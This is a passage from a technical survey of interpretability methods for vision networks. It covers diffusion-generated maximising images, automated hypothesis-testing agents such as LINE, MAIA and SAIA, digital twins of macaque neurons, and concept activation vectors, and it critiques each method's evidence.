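The inputs that DiG-IN finds are lists of numbers, so a person still has to look at the image and name what it shows. A second group of researchers searched for the prompt itself. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimised a "soft prompt", a vector that takes the place of a word:

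t* = arg max E_z[a(G(z, t))].

Here t is the soft prompt, G is the diffusion model, and E_z is the average over different starting noise z. The program draws new noise at every step, because a prompt optimised for one noise pattern might not work with any other. For the "padlock" output of one classifier, the resulting images showed a wood pattern but no padlock. But a soft prompt doesn't have to match any real word, so nobody can read it.

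Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, made the prompt readable by restricting it to real words:

1. The program starts with a template such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills the blanks. A learned vector p placed before the template influences its choices.
2. A technique called Gumbel-softmax picks one word for each blank but still lets a gradient pass through the choice. A table then converts BERT's words to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
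3. Stable Diffusion makes one image in four denoising steps, and the program measures the activation.
4. The gradient runs back through the tested network, the diffusion model, the text encoder, the word choice and BERT to p, which is the only thing that changes.

After such a long path, the gradient was often too weak to guide the search. The program therefore remembers, for each blank i, the word yᵢ that has given the best results on average so far, and rewards BERT for predicting it. The full loss for one unit is

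L = ℓ(a) − Σᵢ log sᵢ(yᵢ),

where sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability BERT gives to the remembered word. For a hidden unit, ℓ(a) is −a. For a class output, it is −log a, with a as the class probability. The second term needs only BERT, so its gradient has a much shorter path to p. Averaging over all the images made with a word prevents one lucky image from deciding the matter. Another option is to search without gradients at all, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do in LINE.

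#### How well the learned prompts work

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on a ResNet-50 with 30 ImageNet classes. People had judged that the five most important hidden units for each class all responded to the object itself in 15 "object" classes, and to something else in 15 "context" classes. Each prompt produced 100 images per class, and the table shows how many the classifier assigned to the intended class.

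| Prompt | Context classes | Object classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER without the remembered words | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

The remembered words are clearly essential. For object classes, though, ten minutes of searching did hardly better than typing the class name. Searching helped with the context classes, where the surroundings that DEXTER added could help. The scores are based on correct labels, so they are little evidence of how well the method works for hidden units.

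In a separate study, 100 online workers compared generated images with photographs on which a heat map marked the area that activated a hidden unit. They chose "no similarity" less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer. They more often matched DEXTER's images by meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, colour or texture. This may simply be because real words specify objects better and soft prompts specify textures better. If so, DiffExplainer may suit units in early layers better.

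#### Having a language model explain the images

DEXTER can also write a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. One copy of GPT-4o mini describes each image in a sentence, and another writes the report from those descriptions. To test whether the reports were accurate, Carnemolla and colleagues extracted visual cues from them and added these to the class name in a new prompt. The average number of images with the intended label rose from 64.7 to 81.1 out of 100. The number rose for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven.

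They conclude that the reports reflect the classifier's behaviour, but the scores may instead reflect what Stable Diffusion can draw. "A picture of a puck" scored 0, and adding ice hockey players raised the score to 79. The classifier may rely on the players, or Stable Diffusion may not draw a recognisable puck without them. For "miniskirt", the score rose from 19 to 100, but the added cue was "women wearing miniskirts", which repeats the class name. Checking which images contain the object would help separate the two explanations.

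They also started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the final scores barely changed. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start. Stable Diffusion's biases could still have influenced the results, since they were the same in both versions of the search.

#### Finding biases in a classifier

The clearest results come from two image collections with known biases. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. When Carnemolla and colleagues searched for single words, they found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the "land bird" output and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the "water bird" output, none of which names a bird. In CelebA, a collection of faces with few blond men, the words for "blonde" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

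They then used CLIP to compare the words with the training photographs, which let them pick out unusual groups such as water birds on land. Training a new classifier to do well on every group gave these accuracies for the worst one:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Groups found with DEXTER's words | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| True group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

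The words were about as useful as knowing the true groups. Finding them required only the classifier, but sorting the photographs and retraining also required the original images and their class labels.

The written reports are less convincing. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. People gave the four reports average ratings of 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5, but they had already read in the question whether the classifier was biased and how. The report on the biased classifier's younger group discussed skin tone and facial features before mentioning a "slight focus" on men, so someone who didn't know the answer might have picked the wrong bias.

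A better test would have people read the reports without this information and guess which classifier was biased. Stable Diffusion may also draw certain skin tones more often regardless of the classifier, so the program should write a comparison report on images from a plain prompt, such as "a person in their twenties".

### What a maximising image leaves open

A maximising image proves that at least one such image excites the unit, but it doesn't show how often the network receives similar ones. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to find images that CLIP assigned to a class with high confidence but another classifier did not. CLIP labelled stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a bar in outer space "space bar". Online, they found many similar photographs that confirmed the first mistake but only a few that fitted the second, a difference that the DiG-IN images alone would not have shown.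 CLIP also gave the label "steel arch bridge" to 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts.

The search also misses images that excite the unit less strongly. If a unit's activation is 10 for whirlpools, 8 for lakes and 7 for wet glass, the search will tend to produce whirlpools, and the researcher may name the unit after them. The researcher could instead search for images with an activation near 7 by minimising (a(x) − 7)², starting from several prompts.

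The hardest question is which part of the image matters. Suppose an image consists of an object u and a background v, and the unit responds only to the object. A search that balances activation against the probability p of such an image maximises

a(u) + λ log p(u, v) = a(u) + λ log p(u) + λ log p(v | u).

The background appears only in the last term, so the search settles on the background most likely to appear with that object. For a lawn mower, this is a lawn, even though the unit doesn't respond to grass. Diffusion models don't calculate this sum, but they tend to draw likely combinations, which should have a similar effect on anything the unit doesn't respond to.

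To test how much their images reflected the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the first network's altered photographs into quarters and rearranged them, swapped the colour channels in the second's, and blurred the third's. The same generator produced jumbled, wrongly coloured or blurred images for the altered classes, and often normal-looking images for the ordinary ones.

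They also investigated why the images for some outputs showed odd views, such as a school bus at the edge of the picture. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed a typical view of the whole bus. When they put these photographs in a separate class and trained a new network, the images for that class showed whole buses.

Both experiments are good evidence that a unit's strong preference can override the generator's tendencies. They don't address the grass, because they don't show what the generator produces when the unit has no preference. To test whether the unit responds to the grass, the experimenter can make a matched pair by replacing the lawn with gravel, then measure the activation again.

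### Do such images help people predict a unit's response?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well maximising images help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw examples of what excited a channel in GoogLeNet and what suppressed it, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The examples were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, which relies on handmade rules.

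The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating example, these figures fell to 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing channels that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

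Photographs had an advantage, because the images participants were asked about were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. That seems fair, but participants can predict a unit's response correctly without knowing its cause, for example when mowers and grass always appear together and only one of them excites the unit.

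*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a more direct test of whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and were asked which copy activated the unit more. One patch was in the position that reduced the activation most, and the other in the position that reduced it least. Supporters of synthetic images had expected these images to help with the task, because they are supposed to isolate what excites a unit.

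Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, about the same as with photographs or a mixture of the two, and 60% of the time without any examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave about 63%. Neither synthetic images nor photographs, therefore, helped participants much in finding the part of a photograph that mattered. The test was fairly coarse, since a square patch may cover several things at once. Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

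The result held for newer networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, 767 units and over 1,900 participants. Participants answered about 80% correctly with photographs, which helped more than synthetic images in every network tested with both. Synthetic images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist invisible pixel changes than for an ordinary one, as one would expect if such patterns interfere with the search, but photographs still helped far more.

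None of these three studies used images from a diffusion model. More natural images might well help people more, since some participants in the first study found the synthetic ones exhausting to interpret. But the user studies of DiG-IN and DEXTER had people judge realism, similarity and the quality of reports, not which image would activate a unit more. Researchers could test this directly by showing people either DiG-IN images or the photographs that activate the unit most, then a matched pair, such as a mower on grass and the same mower on gravel, and asking whether the activation would change.

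## Automating the cycle of hypothesis and test

DEXTER finds words for a unit by passing a gradient back through the image generator. A simpler approach is to show a language model the results so far and ask what to try next:

1. A language model proposes a concept that might activate the unit.
2. An image model draws pictures of the concept or edits existing ones.
3. The tested network processes the pictures, and a program records the unit's activations.
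4. The language model reads the activations and proposes something better.

Researchers can do all this by hand, but the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 units.

### One unit and ten proposals

Zaigrajew and colleagues built a simple version of this cycle in LINE, using a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) and an image generator (SDXL). LINE first measures a unit's average activation for 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. It puts the five classes with the highest averages and five random ones on a scoreboard, generates five pictures of each, and uses the average activation for those pictures as the score. In each of ten rounds, Llama generates a new concept of one to three words based on the scoreboard, and LINE scores it the same way. Llama then generates a broader concept to cover the top three, and LINE returns whichever concept scored highest.

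Unit 1255 is in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 to classify scenes. Its best starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35).

| Round | Llama's proposal | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
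| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 3, Llama classified pool tables, dumbbells and barbells as exercise equipment and proposed weights as their common feature. This explanation fits pool tables poorly, but it led to the highest score.

The later rounds achieved little. Three of the ten proposals repeated starting concepts, probably because the list of forbidden words covers only Llama's own earlier proposals. LINE uses the same random seeds whenever it draws the same concept, so the repeats got exactly the same scores as before.

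"Weightlifting" also doesn't explain why pool tables activated the unit more than dumbbells did. Since the network learned to classify scenes, the unit may respond to a kind of room, such as an indoor space for games and exercise. One could test this by comparing the unit's responses to images of people lifting weights in a gym, people lifting weights on a beach, and an empty gym, but LINE made none of these comparisons.

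Five pictures per concept is also a small sample. If the activations for one concept have a standard deviation of 1, the average of five pictures has a standard error of 0.45. The scoreboard for unit 1255 ended up with 18 concepts. Even if all 18 excited the unit equally, the highest average would be about 0.8 above the true value. The winning concept therefore needs testing on new pictures before anyone relies on its score.

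### What the repeated rounds add

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other programs on 100 units from each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose from fixed vocabularies, while Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) uses one model to describe crops of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly and another to summarise the descriptions. AUC and MAD, the CoSy scores, compare a unit's responses to generated pictures of the concept with its responses to ordinary photographs. The correlation uses only photographs and measures how closely a unit's activation follows each photograph's similarity to the description, as computed by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

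| Program | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best starting concept only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

The rounds of proposals raised both CoSy scores but hardly changed the correlation. LINE searches for a high average activation, so the rounds seem to find concepts that activate the unit more strongly without describing its overall behaviour much better. Llama supplied the winning concept for only about a quarter of the units, but this rose to as much as 58% when the starting vocabulary was a random 10% of the ImageNet classes. With that smaller vocabulary, AUC fell by no more than 0.06.

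All the correlations are very low. At a correlation of 0.047, the description accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation across photographs. Low correlations are partly unavoidable, because most photographs show nothing related to the concept and SigLIP makes errors. But joining LINE's three best concepts with "and" raised the correlation to 0.072, so a single short label leaves out some of what affects activation.

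LINE's lead over DnD on this measure is also doubtful. DnD's code had a bug that affected the two transformers. On the four convolutional networks, DnD averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056.

#### Removing the object

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by editing photographs. They selected Places365 photographs that strongly activated a unit and had Qwen-Image-Edit remove the object named in the unit's label. Removing a volcano or a steam train cut the activation of the corresponding unit to nearly zero.

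In other cases, the editor left the object in place, in two pictures for one unit and one picture for another. For a third unit, the activation rose in one of six pictures, even though the removals had mostly worked. Some edited pictures came back at a different resolution, which may have lowered the activation by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a failure comes from a wrong label or a faulty edit. Resizing every picture to match its original and adding sham edits would help. A success rate over all the units tried would be more informative than selected examples.

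### An agent that chooses its own experiments

LINE runs the same kind of test every time. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, had earlier given a language model more freedom. Their system, MAIA, consisted of GPT-4V and a library of Python functions. GPT-4V wrote short programs with these functions, read the results and decided what to test next. The functions could:

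- find the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most;
- generate pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5;
- edit pictures with InstructPix2Pix;
- ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which knew nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe what some pictures showed;
- record results for later experiments.

MAIA could compare a neuron's response to a bow tie on a pet with its response to one on a child, or add antelope horns to an image of a horse and test whether the activation changed.

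Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's descriptions on 300 units from three networks. GPT-4 used the descriptions to write prompts for pictures that should activate a unit and for unrelated pictures. In the last stage of a ResNet-152, the pictures that best matched MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for those that matched least. The averages were 5.41 and 2.04 for MILAN, which runs no experiments and only describes the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. In the first layer, the two programs performed about equally (7.28 and 3.53 for MAIA, 7.23 and 3.38 for MILAN). Experiments with generated pictures may not help much with the simple patterns that early units detect.

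#### Units with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real hidden unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units. Each combined Grounding DINO, a detector that locates whatever a text describes, with a program that outlines what the detector locates. A unit's activation was the detector's confidence. Some units responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash.

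People saw the true answer and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. The experts used the same tools as MAIA but described only a quarter of the units, or about 21, so the 53% result is effectively a tie. These figures don't show how often MAIA was right, because the better of two descriptions can still be wrong.

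#### Choosing units that ignore the background

A more practical test used a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown with a particular background. Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA search the 50 most informative units in the last layer for those that responded to a breed regardless of background, and it picked 22. A simple classifier using only those units scored 83.7% on pictures with different pairings of breed and background, compared with 73.1% for the original network. Choosing 22 units with a standard statistical method gave 75.7%, or 86.5% when that method could use balanced pictures, which MAIA was not given.

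This is good evidence that MAIA's experiments revealed something useful about the units, because better-sounding descriptions alone would not have improved the accuracy.

#### Reported failures

The image tools did not always follow MAIA's instructions. MAIA's prompt therefore told it to request replacements instead of removals, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, but some edits still failed. Switching to a better image model, DALL-E 3, improved MAIA's descriptions. MAIA did worse when it could use only photographs or only generated pictures.

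Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needed people to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few pictures. Both are problems with the choice of experiments, so better pictures alone wouldn't solve them.

### Making the agent test its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check against premature conclusions. Their agent, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools similar to MAIA's. It looks for properties that affect a classifier's score for an object, such as flowers in a vase. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a self-evaluation step tests it:

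1. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten include the suspected property.
2. An image model draws the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
3. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA examines the pictures and scores, forms new hypotheses and runs more experiments.

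In one case, SAIA first concluded that a classifier favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The highest-scoring self-evaluation pictures showed children interacting with the bears, so SAIA revised its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, out of a maximum of ten.

#### 130 classifiers with planted dependencies

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers, each with a dependency they had planted. For example, a bird classifier might give higher scores to birds on beaches. Grounding DINO first looks for a bird. If it finds one, SigLIP checks for a beach, and the program lowers the score if there isn't one. When the dependency involves the person using or wearing the object, FairFace, a model that estimates age and gender, does the second check instead. Some dependencies are deliberately unusual, such as higher scores for aprons worn by men.

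The planted answers are only as accurate as the models that apply them. If SigLIP mistakes a sandy desert for a beach, the classifier actually responds to sand, and an agent that correctly reports this could get a lower score. The dependencies also follow simple rules that are easy to state, so success on this test is evidence that SAIA can find such rules, but many hidden units are likely to be harder to describe.

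Li and colleagues tested each conclusion by generating 20 new pictures and counting how many received the predicted high or low score. SAIA's conclusions improved over the rounds and ended up scoring higher than those from a MAIA-style agent without self-evaluation, and higher than the best of ten MAIA-style runs. But this test is almost the same as the self-evaluation SAIA uses to improve its answers, which gives SAIA an advantage.

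Comparing the descriptions with the planted answers is a more independent test. When the dependencies were strong, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth in 59% to 62% of comparisons with the three alternatives. This is a modest improvement over the 50% that would indicate a tie.

#### Why "or" is harder than "and"

Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers that depended on two properties. Five gave a high score only if both were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. The other five required only one of the two, as with a bench that was either wooden or on a beach.

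| Rule and agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| AND, MAIA | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| OR, SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| OR, MAIA | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Each rule had only five classifiers, so SAIA's 80% and 20% are four successes and one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.21 in Fisher's exact test). But there is a good reason to expect such a difference. Suppose SAIA has found only "wooden". Under the AND rule, most wooden benches in the self-evaluation score low because they are not on beaches, which shows that something is missing. Under the OR rule, every wooden bench scores high, so SAIA can detect the mistake only if some of the benches made of other materials happen to be on beaches.

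Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one property. This can explain only one of its four failures with the OR rule, because in the other three it found neither property. For the bench classifier, SAIA concluded that the classifier preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

Editing may have made the OR rule harder to identify too. If a wooden bench is on a beach, changing only the material or only the setting leaves the score high, so neither seems to matter. Drawing all four combinations, as in the crossed wolf experiment, would distinguish the two rules.

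#### When the image tool fails

To test how SAIA handles bad pictures, Li and colleagues replaced half of its prompts with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, but an agent is more likely to misinterpret a unit when the picture shows the right object with an unnoticed change in lighting or background.

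In the second test, Li and colleagues used a classifier that preferred ties worn by men, and changed "a person" in the prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in five different proportions. SAIA found the preference every time, but needed more rounds when the pictures mostly showed men, presumably because it then had few women to compare them with. Even with unaltered prompts, the image model almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. The experiment covered only one classifier, so it's weak evidence that SAIA can cope with bias in general.

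Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector, and then tested five of its conclusions on photographs. All five preferences were in the same direction as in the generated pictures, but their sizes changed. CLIP's score for "teacher" was 0.05 higher when a generated picture showed a classroom, and 0.02 higher when a photograph did. YOLOv8's preference for certain views of bikers was 0.03 in generated pictures and 0.15 in photographs.

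### Describing neurons in the monkey visual cortex

*Letting the neural code speak* applies a similar method to living brains, but without the revision step. Researchers recorded neurons in macaques while the animals looked at photographs. They trained a network, called a digital twin, to predict each neuron's response to any image. The study covers 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area whose neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

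For each neuron, the digital twin selected the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for these photographs and summarised what the captions had in common. It worked from text because such models compare many captions more reliably than many images. Gemini then wrote 15 prompts from the summary, and Imagen 4.0 generated the images. For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, the researchers did the same with the 15 photographs that gave the lowest predicted responses.

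The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the predicted response to a picture fell in the most extreme 5% or 1% of predicted responses to photographs. The programs rotated, shifted and rescaled both kinds of picture to make the response as extreme as possible.

| Area and effect | Generated, extreme 5% | Random photographs, extreme 5% | Generated, extreme 1% | Random photographs, extreme 1% |
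|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppression | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, excitation | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppression | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the figures for generated pictures count the best picture for each neuron. Even without any rotation, the chance that at least one of 15 random photographs lands in the top 5% is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵), so the 8.8% can't be the result for the best of 15. For the top 1%, the chance is 14%, so the descriptions of what excites V4 neurons still do far better than chance. For suppression in V1, 56.6% is hardly above chance, but the 47.8% in the bottom 1% is more convincing. A fairer control would use the best of 15 pictures generated from another neuron's description, which would also share the generated style.

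The monkeys never saw the generated pictures, so the experiment tested whether the words describe the digital twins. The words describe the neurons themselves only if the twins also accurately predict how the neurons respond to generated pictures. The researchers point out that twins of similar design have passed tests in living animals. They kept only neurons whose responses the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 but only 52% in V4, so the 96.1% success rate in V4 applies to about half of the neurons recorded there.

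### Stopping at the first explanation that works

After round 3, most of Llama's proposals for unit 1255 concerned weights and bars, and pool tables no longer appeared in its reasoning except in the summary. More rounds may not solve this. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 20, LINE kept finding higher-scoring concepts until about round 15, but raising the score by refining the same idea doesn't reveal a second kind of image that excites the unit.

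A better method would keep at least two explanations and make images for which they predict different activations. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes an agent that does this for features of language models. It proposes competing hypotheses and tests them with targeted control prompts, and its explanations are better than those written in one attempt. For unit 1255, the competing explanations could be "weightlifting" and "indoor recreation". An image of a barbell on a beach should activate the unit only if "weightlifting" is right, and an image of an empty games room only if "indoor recreation" is.

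The agent should also return to the photographs after accepting an explanation. If 30 of the 100 photographs that activate unit 1255 most strongly contain no weightlifting, the agent can use those 30 to choose starting concepts for another search. The final description can then cover both the weightlifting images and the others.

### Testing only what the image model can draw

LINE gave "weighted axis" a score of 0.16, but this is weak evidence about the unit because the pictures didn't show a recognisable weighted axis. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for abstract concepts, the requested lighting and camera angle often influenced the picture more than the concept did.

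Words with two meanings can cause a similar problem. For another unit in a ResNet-50, LINE's best concept was "organ", with an average activation of 3.55, well above the level that only 1% of photographs exceed. CoSy gave the same description an AUC of just 0.52, possibly because LINE's prompts produced musical instruments and CoSy's produced body parts. "Pipe organ" would have been a less ambiguous description.

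To prevent both mistakes, the cycle should include a blind check of what each picture shows. The program can then mark a concept as untested if too few pictures show it, instead of giving it a low score. MAIA's second copy of GPT-4V could run this check, although calling it was optional in MAIA.

The experimenter needs another source of images for concepts that the generator can't draw. SAIA sometimes edited a photograph when a prompt failed. For a V1 neuron that responds to stripes at a particular angle and spacing, a few lines of code can draw the exact pattern. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect general image models to struggle with medical and satellite images, so labelled photographs may be the only option there.

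### Finding and confirming a concept with the same generator

LINE and CoSy both generate images with SDXL. Suppose SDXL usually puts a large mirror in its pictures of gyms, and a unit responds to mirrors. LINE might label the unit "gym", and CoSy would confirm the label because its new pictures of gyms would contain mirrors too, whatever the random seed.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested for this bias by replacing SDXL with another image model, FLUX.1, in LINE but not in CoSy.

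| Generator in LINE | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, as in CoSy | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |

The CoSy scores fell, while the correlation, which uses no generated pictures, stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the matching generator raised LINE's CoSy scores. The matching generator seems to account for about a fifth of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC and about a third of its lead in MAD.

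The experiment still needs a test that also changes the generator in CoSy. If matching generators explain the result, concepts found with FLUX.1 should score higher than those found with SDXL when FLUX.1 also generates the test images. If the SDXL concepts still score higher, SDXL may be better for finding concepts.

To guard against a generator's biases when studying a single unit, the experimenter can search with one generator and confirm the result with another. Two generators trained on similar pictures may still share a bias, such as including mirrors in gyms. The experimenter should therefore also edit the mirror out of some gym pictures, add one to pictures of other rooms, and calculate a score from photographs alone.

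## Checking that the result holds for photographs

Testing with a second generator can reveal the biases of the first, but both make synthetic images. Most researchers want to know what a unit responds to in photographs.

### Three questions about realism

Calling synthetic images "realistic enough" could mean that they look real to people, that the network responds to them as it does to photographs of the same things, or that the conclusion about the concept also holds for photographs. The third is what matters, and the first two are poor substitutes for it.

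People can't easily tell what a network will react to. Nebioglu and colleagues' detector labeled real photographs as fake because they had lost fine detail. A crude render may look obviously artificial and still activate a shape-sensitive unit just as a photograph would.

A network can also respond differently to generated images than to photographs without affecting the conclusion, and the conclusion can fail for photographs even when the average responses match. These activations are invented.

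| Unit | Generated, concept | Generated, control | Photographs, concept | Photographs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 11 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Unit B responds more strongly to generated images whatever they show, but the concept adds 6 to its activation in both generated images and photographs, so the conclusion holds. Unit C has an average activation of 5 for both kinds of image, so comparing averages would reveal no domain gap, even though the concept has no effect on the unit in photographs.

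In the terms of a crossed experiment, the source of the images is one more factor. A domain gap like unit B's is a main effect of the source. Whether the conclusion carries over depends on the interaction between source and concept:

gap in the effect = (concept − control, synthetic) − (concept − control, photographs).

This is 0 for units A and B and 6 for unit C. Kopf and colleagues compared generated images with photographs of the same class, but they showed only that the activations were similar, which would not rule out a unit like C.

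### How a concept direction works

Some of the most detailed evidence on this question comes from concept directions rather than single units. After averaging over positions, a layer with 512 channels turns each image into 512 numbers, or one point in a 512-dimensional space. A concept direction, also called a concept activation vector or CAV, is an arrow in that space that points from images without the concept towards images with it. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract averages:

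v = average activations for concept images − average activations for control images.

TCAV, which introduced concept directions in 2018, instead trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets and used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

To score a concept's influence on a class such as "zebra", TCAV takes photographs of zebras and calculates a gradient g for each one. The gradient lists how much the class score would rise if each channel's activation rose slightly. The product

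S = g · v

is positive if a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is above 0.

Suppose a layer has two channels. Striped images have average activations of (5, 2) and controls (2, 1), so v = (3, 1). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.4, −0.2), then S = 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, which is positive, so a step towards stripes raises the "zebra" score. If 45 of 50 zebra photographs give a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.9.

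This score does not reflect how large S is. A later method, Visual-TCAV, estimates how much of the class score comes from the concept. It calculates each channel's contribution at each position, weights the contributions by the concept direction, keeps those from the parts of the image that show the concept, and adds them up.

Concept directions can be unreliable even with photographs. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that a direction can depend strongly on the choice of control images, which is rather arbitrary. Concepts that often appear together also tend to get similar directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to fix this by making the directions closer to perpendicular.

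*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde et al., 2025) addresses a fault in directions taken from classifiers, which can differ from the direction in which a concept changes the activations. Suppose stripes raise channel 1 only, while bright light raises channels 1 and 2 equally. The best classifier for stripes subtracts channel 2 to cancel the light, so its direction is (1, −1), although stripes change the activations along (1, 0). The paper's alternative, the pattern-based CAV, is designed to follow only the concept's signal.

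### The Milan study

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano (2026) compared directions from generated images with directions from photographs. They chose 41 concepts: 13 textures such as "cracked", 10 materials such as "glass", 10 ImageNet concepts such as "cloister", and 8 others such as "leopard print" for which they collected pictures online. Each concept had 50 to 120 photographs.

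Flux, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 each made 200 images per concept, using one prompt template for objects and another for textures. The activations came from the last two convolutional layers of four ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt.

#### Alignment

The first test measured the cosine between the direction found from generated images and the direction found from photographs for each concept. The table shows averages over the networks and layers.

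| Concept | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Cloister | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Chequered | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cast iron | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 41 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

No generator was best for every concept. GPT-Image-1 did badly on cloisters and Flux did badly on chequered patterns, but in each case the other two generators did much better. All three did badly on cast iron, perhaps because the researchers used the object template, which asks for "a cast iron" shown "in action".

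An average of 0.54 to 0.59 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two sets of photographs agree. *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, De Santis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports this agreement for several concepts, including 0.94 for "honeycombed", 0.93 for "taxi sign" and 0.89 for "newspaper". The average for the generated directions is well below these figures. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the sets of photographs were subsets of one collection and shared its sources and style. Two independent collections would probably agree less.

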